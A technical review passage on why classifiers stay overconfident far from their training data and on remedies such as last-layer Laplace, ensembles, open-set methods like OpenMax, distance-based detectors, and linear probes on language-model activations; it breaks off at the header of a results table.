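On three of the datasets, the method that needs less computation lowered the confidence more. On MNIST it failed almost completely, with an AUROC of 0.096. The researchers suggest that the choice of network and training procedure may have made the variances of the last layer's weights too small, which would leave z large even in the limit, as the bound allows.

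The effect was smaller on natural images. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.625 to 0.459, but it also fell on familiar images, and the AUROC rose only from 0.958 to 0.964. This is unsurprising if unfamiliar natural images rarely lie far out in feature space.

The last-layer method is fast, though. It predicted the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 151 for the all-layer method.

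### Variance that grows faster

The ceiling exists because the standard deviation of the score grows only as fast as its mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) attributes this to the network's finite number of ReLUs. Beyond the last bend, no new features switch on to add uncertainty.

Their remedy adds infinitely many ReLUs with bends spread evenly outwards from the data. With one feature, a ReLU that bends at c contributes max(0, x − c) times an uncertain weight with mean zero. An input at x has passed every bend between 0 and x, so the total extra variance is

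∫₀ˣ σ²(x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3,

where σ² sets its size. There is no need to compute the infinitely many ReLUs one by one, because this formula gives their combined effect.

The variance now grows with the cube of the distance, and its square root grows faster than the mean, so z shrinks like 1/√x and the confidence falls towards 0.5. The extra weights have mean zero, so they don't change the average score. The extra variance is small near the origin, where the method centres the data.

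The next table adds this term, with σ² = 1, to the earlier example with a weight of mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5.

| Input | Without the extra variance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| x = 10 | 0.998 | 0.84 |
| x = 100 | 0.998 | 0.63 |
| x = 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.54 |

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that for any number of classes C, confidence tends to 1/C along every ray. The proof relies on a multiclass version of the probit approximation and on treating the network's output as linear in its weights. In their tests, the extension also brought confidence on heavily scaled digits down to chance, which the last-layer method alone had not done.

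In this form, the extension has little effect on unfamiliar inputs close to the data. The researchers therefore also added variance based on the features in each hidden layer, since an input can look ordinary in pixel space but unusual in feature space. The size of this added variance is a free choice for each layer, and tuning it on noise as well as held-out data improved detection of unfamiliar inputs but slightly worsened calibration on familiar ones. Tuning with outliers closer to the training data strengthened both effects, because a single number per layer can't make the variance large for an outlier and small for a familiar input beside it.

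### Ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Each network settles in a different minimum of the loss, so the ensemble can include solutions that a Gaussian around one minimum would miss.

This works because deep networks have many minima. The loss of a linear classifier with weight decay has only one, so retraining it on the same data gives the same weights. The members of the ensemble would agree everywhere, so their average would be as confident as a single classifier. An ensemble of linear classifiers needs another source of variety, such as a different random sample of the training data for each member.

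Deep ensembles did well under distribution shift in the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, but nothing ensures that their members will disagree about an input far from the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues compared a deep ensemble with the Bayesian methods on five unfamiliar datasets for each network. The table gives the average percentage of unfamiliar inputs that passed a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

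| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 28.4 | 34.9 | 17.6 | 71.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 23.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 74.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |
| With infinite features, tuned on held-out data | 3.9 | 29.6 | 13.8 | 65.8 |
| With infinite features, also tuned on noise | 3.6 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 63.0 |

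The ensemble did better than the ordinary network on two datasets and worse on the other two. The infinite-feature extension did best on all four when tuned with noise, but it still failed to detect 63% of the unfamiliar inputs on CIFAR-100.

One can also combine the two ideas by giving each member of an ensemble its own Gaussian. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), using two image datasets, film reviews and molecules. They trained every network 30 times and built ensembles of up to 20 members. For a single network, adding last-layer Laplace or a similar method generally improved the predicted probabilities on familiar data. With ten or more members, plain ensembles usually did better on familiar data, and the Bayesian versions were only slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

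Jordahn and colleagues suggest that tuning each member separately may be part of the reason, because averaging well-calibrated models can produce an underconfident ensemble. They recommend last-layer Laplace when there is only enough memory for a few networks, and a larger plain ensemble otherwise.

### When the members share their features

Training ten networks takes ten times as much compute as training one. Training several last layers on the same fixed features takes less, but each layer is a linear classifier trained on the same data, so they tend to converge on nearly the same function.

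Gillis and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, measured how much the members of a last-layer ensemble disagree. They trained a small network on five of the CIFAR-10 classes. A penalty that pushed the last layers' weight vectors apart made the weights very different, but the members' predictions stayed nearly the same, with a variance of 0.00005 compared with 0.0221 for an ensemble of ten full networks. Giving each member a small extra layer and penalizing correlations between the outputs of those layers raised the variance to 0.0093. It also lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.135 to 0.090, though the ensemble of full networks reached 0.035.

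On two stronger networks, the same change raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.892 to 0.912 and from 0.922 to 0.946. But variety in the last layer cannot help if the earlier layers give an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one. Gillis and colleagues call this feature collapse. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists the same limitation for last-layer Laplace, which treats the features as certain and can describe only one minimum of the loss.

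### Evidence from language models

Language models are so large that researchers usually apply Bayesian methods to only a small part of the weights, such as the last layer or the small matrices that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds for fine-tuning. The gains on familiar questions have often been modest. *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) applied the Laplace approximation to the answer layer of BERT, an older language model, on common-sense questions. Calibration improved only slightly, and so did accuracy when the model could skip its least confident answers.

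In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used the Qwen3 models to compare several Bayesian fine-tuning methods, most of which covered the LoRA matrices throughout the network. On a standard test of science questions, temperature scaling was often competitive with these methods. The researchers point out that fine-tuning barely improves accuracy on many of the usual test sets, so the Bayesian methods become a computationally heavy form of calibration. On another dataset, the differences between methods shrank as the training set grew, possibly because more data narrows the posterior.

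Results are better when the method also changes the features. Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, argue that ordinary LoRA updates tend to act along a single direction, which can give different inputs similar features before they reach the last layer. They forced the updates to use several directions while training a Gaussian over the last layer's weights. This improved accuracy and calibration over earlier methods on six question-answering benchmarks with two Llama models, for both familiar and shifted questions. The method needs only one pass through the language model per question because only the last layer's weights are uncertain.

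## Which designs make confidence fall with distance from the data?

Averaging over last-layer weights keeps confidence below 1 far from the data, but after a thousand training examples the ceiling can be trillionths below 1. A more direct method measures an input's distance from known examples, and rejects the input or lowers the classifier's confidence if that distance is too large. This reliably handles inputs such as (10, 0), but it also rejects some unusual valid inputs and misses foreign inputs that the distance measure places near familiar ones.

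### Open space risk

Much of this work comes from open-set recognition, where "none of these" must be a possible answer. In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem a formal definition. Open space is the region far from all known examples. Draw a ball around the training data that is large enough to include plenty of open space. Within that ball, the open space risk of a class is

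(volume of open space that the classifier assigns to the class) / (total volume that it assigns to the class).

Ideally, every label would be equally likely at every point in open space. But no uniform probability distribution exists over an infinite space, so the definition compares volumes inside a finite ball.

A linear classifier assigns everything on one side of its boundary to one class. Suppose that the data fit in a ball of radius r, that the larger ball has radius R and the same centre, and that the boundary passes through that centre. The class then gets half of each ball, so with d features its risk is

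1 − (r/R)^d.

If R is ten times r, the risk is 0.99 with two features and within 10⁻¹⁰ of 1 with ten. As R grows, the risk tends to 1, its maximum. Maximizing the SVM's margin doesn't help, because the margin measures only the gap between the classes.

A classifier could bring open space risk to zero by accepting only inputs almost identical to its training examples, but it would then recognize very little. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimize the sum of this risk and a multiple of the training error.

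### A second boundary

Their 1-vs-Set machine adds a second plane parallel to the first:

1. Train a linear SVM and compute the score of every training example.
2. Put one plane at the lowest score in the class of interest and the other at the highest.
3. Move each plane from one example's score to the next for as long as this lowers the total of the open-space penalty and the training error.
4. Accept a new input only if its score falls between the planes.

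The main part of the penalty is δ/δ₊ + δ₊/δ, where δ is the gap between the planes and δ₊ is the gap needed to hold all the positive examples. This sum is smallest when δ equals δ₊, so it discourages both very wide and very narrow slabs.

In the two-Gaussian example, the slab for the right-hand class might run from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 4. It excludes (10, 0) but includes (1, 50) and even (1, 1,000,000). By the ratio above, the slab's risk still tends to 1 as the ball grows, because nearly all of the slab is far from the data. Scheirer and colleagues instead put the risk at zero, because the slab's share of the ball shrinks toward zero.

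The slab is still useful, and in one test it did significantly better than ordinary linear SVMs in all but one of the comparisons. Each classifier learned one object class from examples of it and of five others, then was tested on images from 87 other classes. The researchers compared F-measures (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) instead of accuracy, because a classifier that accepts only one of 100 true examples and none of 100,000 others is still 99.9% accurate.

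### Probabilities that fall in every direction

The probability of belonging to a class must fall in every direction away from the data to bound the region where a classifier accepts inputs as that class. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014) calls this a compact abating probability. A simple example is e^(−d), where d is the distance to the nearest training example of the class. With a threshold of 0.05, the classifier accepts inputs up to about 3 units away.

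Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, proved that any sum of such functions with non-negative weights also has a threshold at which the open space risk is zero. They warn that the classifier may generalize little or not at all at that threshold, and that many classifiers with a reject option don't limit open space risk. For example, an SVM that rejects inputs near its boundary still accepts inputs in the open space on both sides.

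Replacing the flat boundary with a curved one isn't always enough. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel has the score

Σ aᵢ·e^(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b,

where the xᵢ are training examples. Far from all of them, the sum vanishes and the score tends to b. If b is positive, the SVM accepts everything sufficiently remote. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Open-Set Support Vector Machines*, modified the SVM so that the accepted region is always bounded.

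Platt scaling can't bound it, because its sigmoid keeps rising with the score, and Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014) describe a threshold on Platt-calibrated scores as a weak way to reject unknown classes. They and others turned to extreme value theory, which describes the largest or smallest of many random draws. For a quantity that can't go below zero, such as a distance, the smallest values follow a Weibull distribution under mild conditions:

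P(distance ≤ d) = 1 − e^(−(d/λ)^κ).

The scale λ and the shape κ come from the data. The theory suits the task because the edge of a class depends on its most extreme members, not its average ones.

The Weibull-calibrated SVM (W-SVM) trains two SVMs per class. The first is a one-class SVM trained only on the class's own examples, and a Weibull fit converts its score into a probability that the input belongs near them. If that probability is too low, the method rules the class out, which bounds the region where the class can be accepted. The second SVM separates the class from the others. The method fits one Weibull distribution to this SVM's lowest scores on the class's examples and another to its highest scores on the rest, then multiplies the two probabilities they give to get the class's final score. It rejects an input if no class scores above a threshold.

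### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, brought the same idea to AlexNet, an early deep network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax:

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances.
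3. For a new image, take the ten classes with the highest logits and use each class's Weibull fit to estimate the probability that the image is an outlier.
4. Remove part of each of those logits, more if the outlier probability is high, and add the removed amounts together to form the logit of an "unknown" class.
5. Apply a softmax to all 1,001 logits. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is low.

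Suppose an image has one logit of 10 and 999 logits of 0, which gives a confidence of 0.96. If the image is clearly an outlier, the method moves 90% of the top logit to the unknown class. The top logit falls to 1 and the unknown class gets a logit of 9, so "unknown" becomes the most likely class, with a probability of 0.89.

The distance uses all 1,000 logits because the logits of related classes tend to rise together. A real image of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for other sharks and for whales as well as the one for hammerheads. A fooling image usually raises one logit without the rest of that pattern, so it lies far from the class average even though the classifier is highly confident.

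The test set had 50,000 familiar images, 15,000 images from 360 unknown classes and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the original network. Its F-measure was 0.595, compared with 0.407 for the 1-vs-Set machine on the same logits. Fitting the Weibull to more than 20 distances caught more unknown and fooling images but rejected so many familiar ones that the F-measure fell. OpenMax tends to miss unknown classes that are close variants of known ones, such as another species of shark.

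### The Extreme Value Machine

The Extreme Value Machine of Rudd and colleagues gives every training example its own Weibull distribution. For example xᵢ, it takes the nearest examples of other classes, halves their distances, and fits a Weibull to the results. Half the distance to a rival is where the boundary would lie if that rival were the closest one. The probability that a new input x belongs with xᵢ is then

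e^(−(‖x − xᵢ‖/λᵢ)^κᵢ).

With λᵢ = 1 and κᵢ = 3, this probability is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.0003 at a distance of 2. A class's probability is the highest probability from any of its examples, and the method rejects an input if every class falls below a threshold. To save space, it drops examples that others in the same class already cover. On the first 50 ImageNet classes in its tests, it kept 16,309 of 64,817 examples.

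In a test with 15 letters of the alphabet as known classes and the other 11 as unknown, it performed about as well as the W-SVM while storing far fewer examples. One weakness is that the fit uses distances to other classes but ignores how widely the class itself spreads. If the two Gaussians were centred at (−50, 0) and (50, 0), λ would be close to 50, and an input 20 units from any training example could still get a high probability.

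### A distance rule for the two Gaussians

The earlier rule for the plane, which accepts only inputs within 2.45 units of a class centre, also works with other radii r. A fraction e^(−r²/2) of the valid inputs from each class falls outside that class's circle. Some of these fall inside the other circle, so the rule rejects at most this fraction of valid inputs. The table uses the earlier catch-all Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 10, for foreign inputs.

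| Radius | Valid inputs rejected, at most | Foreign inputs accepted | Highest confidence on any accepted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 | 5% | 4.4% | 0.999 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 6.2% | 0.9997 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 10% | 0.99995 |

A confidence threshold that accepts 95% of valid inputs also accepts 99.2% of these foreign ones, because it rejects only a narrow strip along the boundary. The distance rule rejects both (10, 0) and (1, 50) at any radius below 9.

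At a radius of 2.45, the rule also rejects valid inputs such as (4, 0), where the classifier would be right 99.97% of the time if the input came from one of the two classes. About 1 in 90 members of each class lie at least 3 units from the class's centre. Rejecting a few of them at random may be acceptable, but real classes often have small subgroups. If 1% of the right-hand class clustered tightly around (1, 6), the rule would reject all of that group at every radius in the table. In medicine, such a group might be patients with an uncommon form of a disease.

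### Radial basis function networks

Instead of rejecting inputs outright, a radial basis function network lowers the confidence gradually. Its logit for class k is

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl·e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where the sum runs over the training examples x_l. Each example contributes a bump that fades with distance at a rate set by γ. Hein and colleagues quantified how far away the fading takes effect. Let r_min be the distance from x to the nearest training example, and let α be the largest value, over all pairs of classes j and k, of Σ |α_jl − α_kl|. If

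r_min² ≥ (1/γ)·ln(α / ln(1 + Kε)),

then each of the K class probabilities is within ε of 1/K. The proof is short. Every bump at x has height at most e^(−γr_min²), so no two logits can differ by more than α·e^(−γr_min²). The distance condition makes this at most ln(1 + Kε), and the softmax does the rest.

For two classes, γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is 2.9 if α is 100 and only 4.7 if α is 100 million. The width of the bumps matters much more, since widening them by lowering γ to 0.01 makes either distance ten times as long.

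The two-Gaussian example shows the drawback if we put one bump at each class centre, with γ = 0.5, and choose the heights so that the confidence at (1, 0) is 0.88.

| Input | Exact posterior | Two-bump network |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (2, 0) | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| (3, 0) | 0.998 | 0.58 |
| (10, 0) | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.50 |

The theorem guarantees that confidence is at most 0.51 at any point more than 3.3 units from both centres. But the network's confidence is already far too low at (3, 0), and about 2% of the right-hand class lies beyond x₁ = 3. More bumps would fit the valid region better, but confidence would still have to start falling near the edge of the data. Hein and colleagues called proving a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

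### An extra class that takes over

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, kept the ordinary network and added one class for foreign inputs. Let G(x) be the feature vector before the last layer. The familiar classes keep their linear logits w_k·G(x) + b_k, while the extra class has

w·G(x)² + b,

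where the square applies to each feature separately and every entry of w is positive. Far from the data, a quadratic outgrows any linear function. The researchers proved that no familiar class's probability can then tend to 1, and that for almost every input to a ReLU network, the extra class wins once the input is scaled up far enough.

The guarantee doesn't specify how far from the data a point must be before it applies. In the two-Gaussian example, suppose the logits are x₁ and −x₁, and the extra class has the logit c(x₁² + x₂²) − 3. With c = 0.2, the extra class's logit exceeds the right-hand class's beyond x₁ = 7.1 on the x₁-axis, and at (10, 0) it is 17 against 10. With c = 0.1, the crossing moves out to x₁ = 12.4, so the classifier still assigns (10, 0) to the right-hand class with a confidence of 0.95.

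The method, called PreLoad, needs a collection of outliers to set these numbers during training. The researchers used 300,000 random images. The outliers are also needed because unfamiliar images often have short feature vectors, and the quadratic term is smallest when the features are zero. For such images, the formula alone lowers the extra logit, and the network has to learn from the outliers to compensate.

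### Distance-aware last layers

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Jeremiah Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, can be trained without outliers. It replaces the linear last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which treats the score as a random function whose values at two feature vectors are strongly correlated if the vectors are close and almost independent if they are far apart. The training labels therefore determine the score well near the data but carry no information about it far away, where the average score returns to zero and the variance returns to its value before training.

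As inputs move away from the data, a linear last layer's average score and its standard deviation grow together, so confidence levels off at a ceiling. With a Gaussian process last layer, the average score shrinks to zero, so confidence falls to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Practical versions approximate the Gaussian process with a finite set of random features, so their confidence only roughly reaches 1/K.

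The last layer can measure distance only between feature vectors, so the earlier layers must not map distant inputs to the same feature vector. SNGP discourages this in residual networks, where each block adds a correction to its input, by using spectral normalization to limit how much the correction changes with the input. If the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than c times the distance between the inputs, with c below 1, the block multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c, so it can't map two different inputs to the same output.

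The guarantee loosens as blocks are added. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58-fold. Preserving distances between raw inputs also isn't entirely desirable, because shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change its pixel values more than replacing the object in it does.

### Measuring distance in feature space

Other methods leave the network alone and measure distance between its feature vectors. The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian to each class's features, with a mean μ_k for each class and a shared covariance matrix Σ. Its score for a feature vector z is the smallest value over the classes of

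(z − μ_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ_k).

A high score means that z is far from every class, relative to how much the features normally vary in that direction. The formula restores the quadratic term that cancels out of a linear classifier's log-odds. In the two-Gaussian example, the score is the squared distance to the nearest centre, so thresholding it gives the circles in the earlier table.

A nearest-neighbour detector scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest training example, without assuming that the data has a particular shape. If the training set had twenty examples near (1, 6), a fifth-nearest-neighbour rule would accept new examples from that subgroup, while the circles would reject them. The detector has to store and search the training features.

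Mukhoti and colleagues proposed deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which models the full density of the features as a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, and flags inputs where that density is low. Rashid and colleagues note that such methods rely on the features being roughly Gaussian and need a threshold for each dataset.

### When foreign images look more likely

Generative models estimate the density of the images themselves, which seems to be what ordinary classifiers lack, but they can give unfamiliar images a high likelihood. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images. Hein and colleagues cited this finding as a reason to train on noise instead of relying on a generative model.

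This can happen even when the model fits well. Suppose familiar inputs follow the earlier Gaussian with 1,000 features of variance 1, and foreign inputs have the same mean but a variance of 0.25 in each feature. Under the exact density of the familiar inputs, a typical foreign input is about 10¹⁶³ times as likely as a typical familiar one, because it lies closer to the centre. Nalisnick and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the photographs. The house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less.

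Nearest-neighbour distance also fails in this example, because a foreign input is typically about 35 units from any given training example, while two training examples are about 45 units apart. A detector could instead flag inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. That would work almost perfectly here, since foreign inputs lie about 16 units from the centre and familiar ones about 32.

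### Which distance?

Every method above depends on a choice of metric, and a metric that works well for one method can work badly for another. On AlexNet features, Rudd and colleagues found that the Extreme Value Machine performed poorly with Euclidean distance, so they used cosine similarity, which compares only directions. But a rival method that compares inputs with class averages rejected nearly everything when it used cosine similarity.

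Like the cosine classifier, though, cosine similarity gives (10, 0) the same score as the class centre, so Bendale and Boult combined it with Euclidean distance in OpenMax. Euclidean distance depends on units. If someone recorded x₂ in units 100 times as large, (1, 50) would become (1, 0.5), half a unit from the centre. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by dividing by the spread of each feature, but the correction is only as accurate as the estimate of that spread from the training data.

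When inputs have many features, distance from the centre can be a poor way to detect a change in just one of them. In the earlier example with 1,000 Gaussian features, suppose foreign inputs differ only in the first feature, which has mean 3 instead of 0. That feature alone would separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98. Distance from the centre has an AUROC of only 0.56, because random variation in the other 999 features affects the distance much more than the shift does.

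Reducing the number of features can help, but it also leaves the discarded features unconstrained. If a detector keeps only x₁ and accepts values between 0 and 4, the accepted region in the plane is the infinite slab of the 1-vs-Set machine. Bendale and Boult prove that zero risk after a linear projection implies zero risk in the original space, but only within a ball of fixed size. They also note that any remaining risk can grow exponentially with the number of discarded dimensions.

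A deep network discards information in a similar way. A bounded region of feature space can correspond to an unbounded set of images, and if feature collapse has mapped different images to the same point, no distance measured in that space can separate them. SNGP is designed to prevent this collapse during training, whereas detectors added afterwards can only use the features the network has already learned.

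### Remote noise and ordinary test images

Rashid and colleagues tested several of these designs on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 10,000, and on six less extreme foreign datasets, two of them also noise. The table shows the percentage of foreign inputs accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The plain extra class has a linear logit, like the other classes.

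| Training data | Foreign inputs | Ordinary network | Outlier Exposure | Plain extra class | PreLoad | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Remote noise | 100 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary datasets | 10.9 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 47.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Remote noise | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary datasets | 51.1 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 38.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Remote noise | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
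| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary datasets | 77.2 | 60.2 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 66.0 |

PreLoad and DDU both detected all the remote noise. On the ordinary datasets, the plain extra class did about as well as PreLoad, so the improvement there seems to come from training an extra class on outliers. The quadratic logit helps only far from the training data. DDU did much worse on the ordinary datasets, and on the digits it did worse than plain confidence. The comparison is uneven, because DDU was the only one of the four remedies trained without outliers.

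In the 2019 survey *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues, several of whom had developed the open-set methods, judged the existing techniques "genuinely insufficient" for unknown inputs, especially with deep networks. Since then, better features have made distance more useful. In Cha and Lee's comparison, distance did best on two of the three ImageNet networks, though those results were for images that differ clearly from ImageNet. Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* improves the Mahalanobis detector by first rescaling every feature vector to the same length, which makes the classes fit a shared covariance better. Like cosine similarity, however, it can't detect magnified features.

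## How do linear probes on language models behave on unfamiliar text?

A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Researchers train probes to predict, for example, whether an answer is correct. On unfamiliar text, probes often rank answers less well, and their probabilities can be far off. The clearest evidence is for two causes. The probe's direction may stop tracking correctness, or the scores of a whole group of texts may shift together. Extreme activations could also produce extreme scores, but there is little evidence on how often this happens.

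### From activations to a probability

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To build a probe, researchers run the model on labelled examples, save the activation h at one layer and one token, and fit a weight vector w and a bias b. The language model stays unchanged. The probe gives a new text the score w·h + b, and a sigmoid turns that score into a probability.

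In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) built probes to check medical answers. They took 500 exam questions from the MedQA collection and paired each with one correct and one wrong answer. A separate model rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, an abbreviated clinical note and colloquial internet writing. The researchers trained logistic regression probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions, using four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the probes on the other 100 questions in all four styles.

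A probe's output can look like the model's own estimate of whether it is right, because logistic regression is designed to output probabilities and activations can contain information that the model's answers don't reveal. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. On four models, the probes separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94, while measures based on the model's output reached at most 0.64. The probes' advantage disappeared on more ordinary questions.

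Probes can also give useful probabilities on familiar questions. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate probe for each of seven datasets to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly. For Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, the probe's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.116, compared with 0.246 when the model stated its own confidence. But a low score doesn't always mean the probe is useful. On a much harder set of factual questions, the same model was right 3.1% of the time and the probe scored 0.0306, while a constant guess of 3.1% would have scored 0.0300 or less.

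### What can raise the score

As in the last layer of an image classifier, the score depends on both the activation's length and its angle to the weight vector. Only the angle measures how well the activation matches the probe's direction. Suppose w has length 1, b is 0, h has length 100 and the cosine of the angle is 0.02. The score is then 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. Doubling the length of h without changing its direction raises the score to 4 and the probability to 0.98, although h matches the probe's direction no better than before.

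A long weight vector has the same effect. The medical probes were trained on only 800 statements, using activations with 2,304 to 4,096 entries, so some hyperplane could probably fit every training label. The penalty on long weight vectors was also small, equivalent to a λ of about 0.001 in the earlier notation. This may be why many of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

A change of style can also raise a probe's scores. If it shifts every activation by the same vector δ, it adds w·δ to every score, where w is the probe's weight vector. If w has length 1, and δ has length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with w, every score rises by 3. This raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.95, whether or not the answer is correct.

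Some probes don't need iterative training. Cho and colleagues separately averaged the activations for correct and incorrect answers, then classified each new activation by which average it was closer to. After they reduced the activations to a few dimensions, this worked about as well as a trained probe, with AUROCs within 0.02 of each other.

The two methods can behave very differently far from the data. If μ_c and μ_i are the two averages, the log-odds in the centroid method are

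||h − μ_i|| − ||h − μ_c||.

By the triangle inequality, the difference between a point's distances to the two class averages can never exceed the distance between the averages. In the two-Gaussian example, the centroid method gives a confidence of 0.88 at both the class centre and (10, 0), and 0.51 at (1, 50). The cap is useful only if the averages are close together, because a separation of 20 units allows a confidence within about two billionths of 1. The AUROC comparison used ordinary TruthfulQA answers, so it is weak evidence about points far from the training data.

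Activation length seems to matter little on familiar text. Cho and colleagues found absolute correlations below 0.15 between the probe and simple activation statistics, including length. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to predict how badly a model would predict each next token. On GPT-2, the rank correlation between probe score and loss was 0.514. It fell to 0.289 after controlling for the model's output confidence, and stayed there after also controlling for activation length. Neither result rules out a large effect on text with unusually long activations.

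### When the direction stops tracking correctness

The AUROC within a new dataset measures how well the probe ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Shifting or stretching the scores doesn't change the AUROC, so if it falls, the probe's direction separates correct from incorrect answers less well.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested how a linear probe handles unfamiliar questions, using six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probe used the activation at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Its direction ran from the average activation before wrong answers to the average before right ones. The researchers learned this direction from trivia questions and applied it unchanged to other subjects.

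| Test questions | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| School mathematics word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

Training on more trivia questions didn't improve the result on word problems, so noise in the estimated direction is an unlikely explanation. Directions trained on the word problems did reasonably well, which suggests the activations contained a usable signal in a different direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used neither a sigmoid nor a threshold, so their experiment can't show whether the probabilities would have been right.

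Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on TruthfulQA transferred much worse to other datasets. The table gives the AUROC on TruthfulQA and the average AUROC on three other datasets. In the last column, the probe was trained on several datasets, but never on the one used for testing.

| Model | TruthfulQA | Other datasets, trained on TruthfulQA | Other datasets, trained on several |
|---|---|---|---|
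| GPT-2-Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

On another dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA direction.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 unusual questions, while the trivia collection is large and varied. The probes also differed, since one judged a supplied answer and the other predicted whether the model was about to answer correctly. Training on varied questions seems to help in both cases, although Cho and colleagues saw little benefit in the small GPT-2 models.

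Probes can perform worse on a new dataset even within the same subject. The medical probes had an average AUROC of about 0.78 on textbook-style MedQA. This average fell by only 0.03 on medical specialties absent from training, but by 0.12 on the medical questions in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions.

Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in MedQA's format without changing the answers, and the probe's AUROC did not improve. When the model that had written the training text rewrote the answers as well, the AUROC rose to 0.73. One possible reason is that this model tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. In the rewritten MedQA sets, word count alone separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77. Part of the probe's apparent ability to recognize correct answers may therefore come from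 the rewriting model's habits.

### When the scores shift together

A probe can keep ranking answers fairly well while its scores move up or down as a group. A threshold of 0.5 then accepts too many answers or too few.

In the medical study, switching from textbook prose to clinical notes made one probe accept far fewer statements and another accept far more. Each style had 200 test statements, half of them correct. The reported accuracy and F-measure imply that the Gemma-3-4B probe accepted 93 statements in textbook prose but only 15 in clinical notes, while the Qwen2.5-7B probe went from 89 to 158.

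For Llama-3-8B, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00.

| Writing style | AUROC | Best threshold | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
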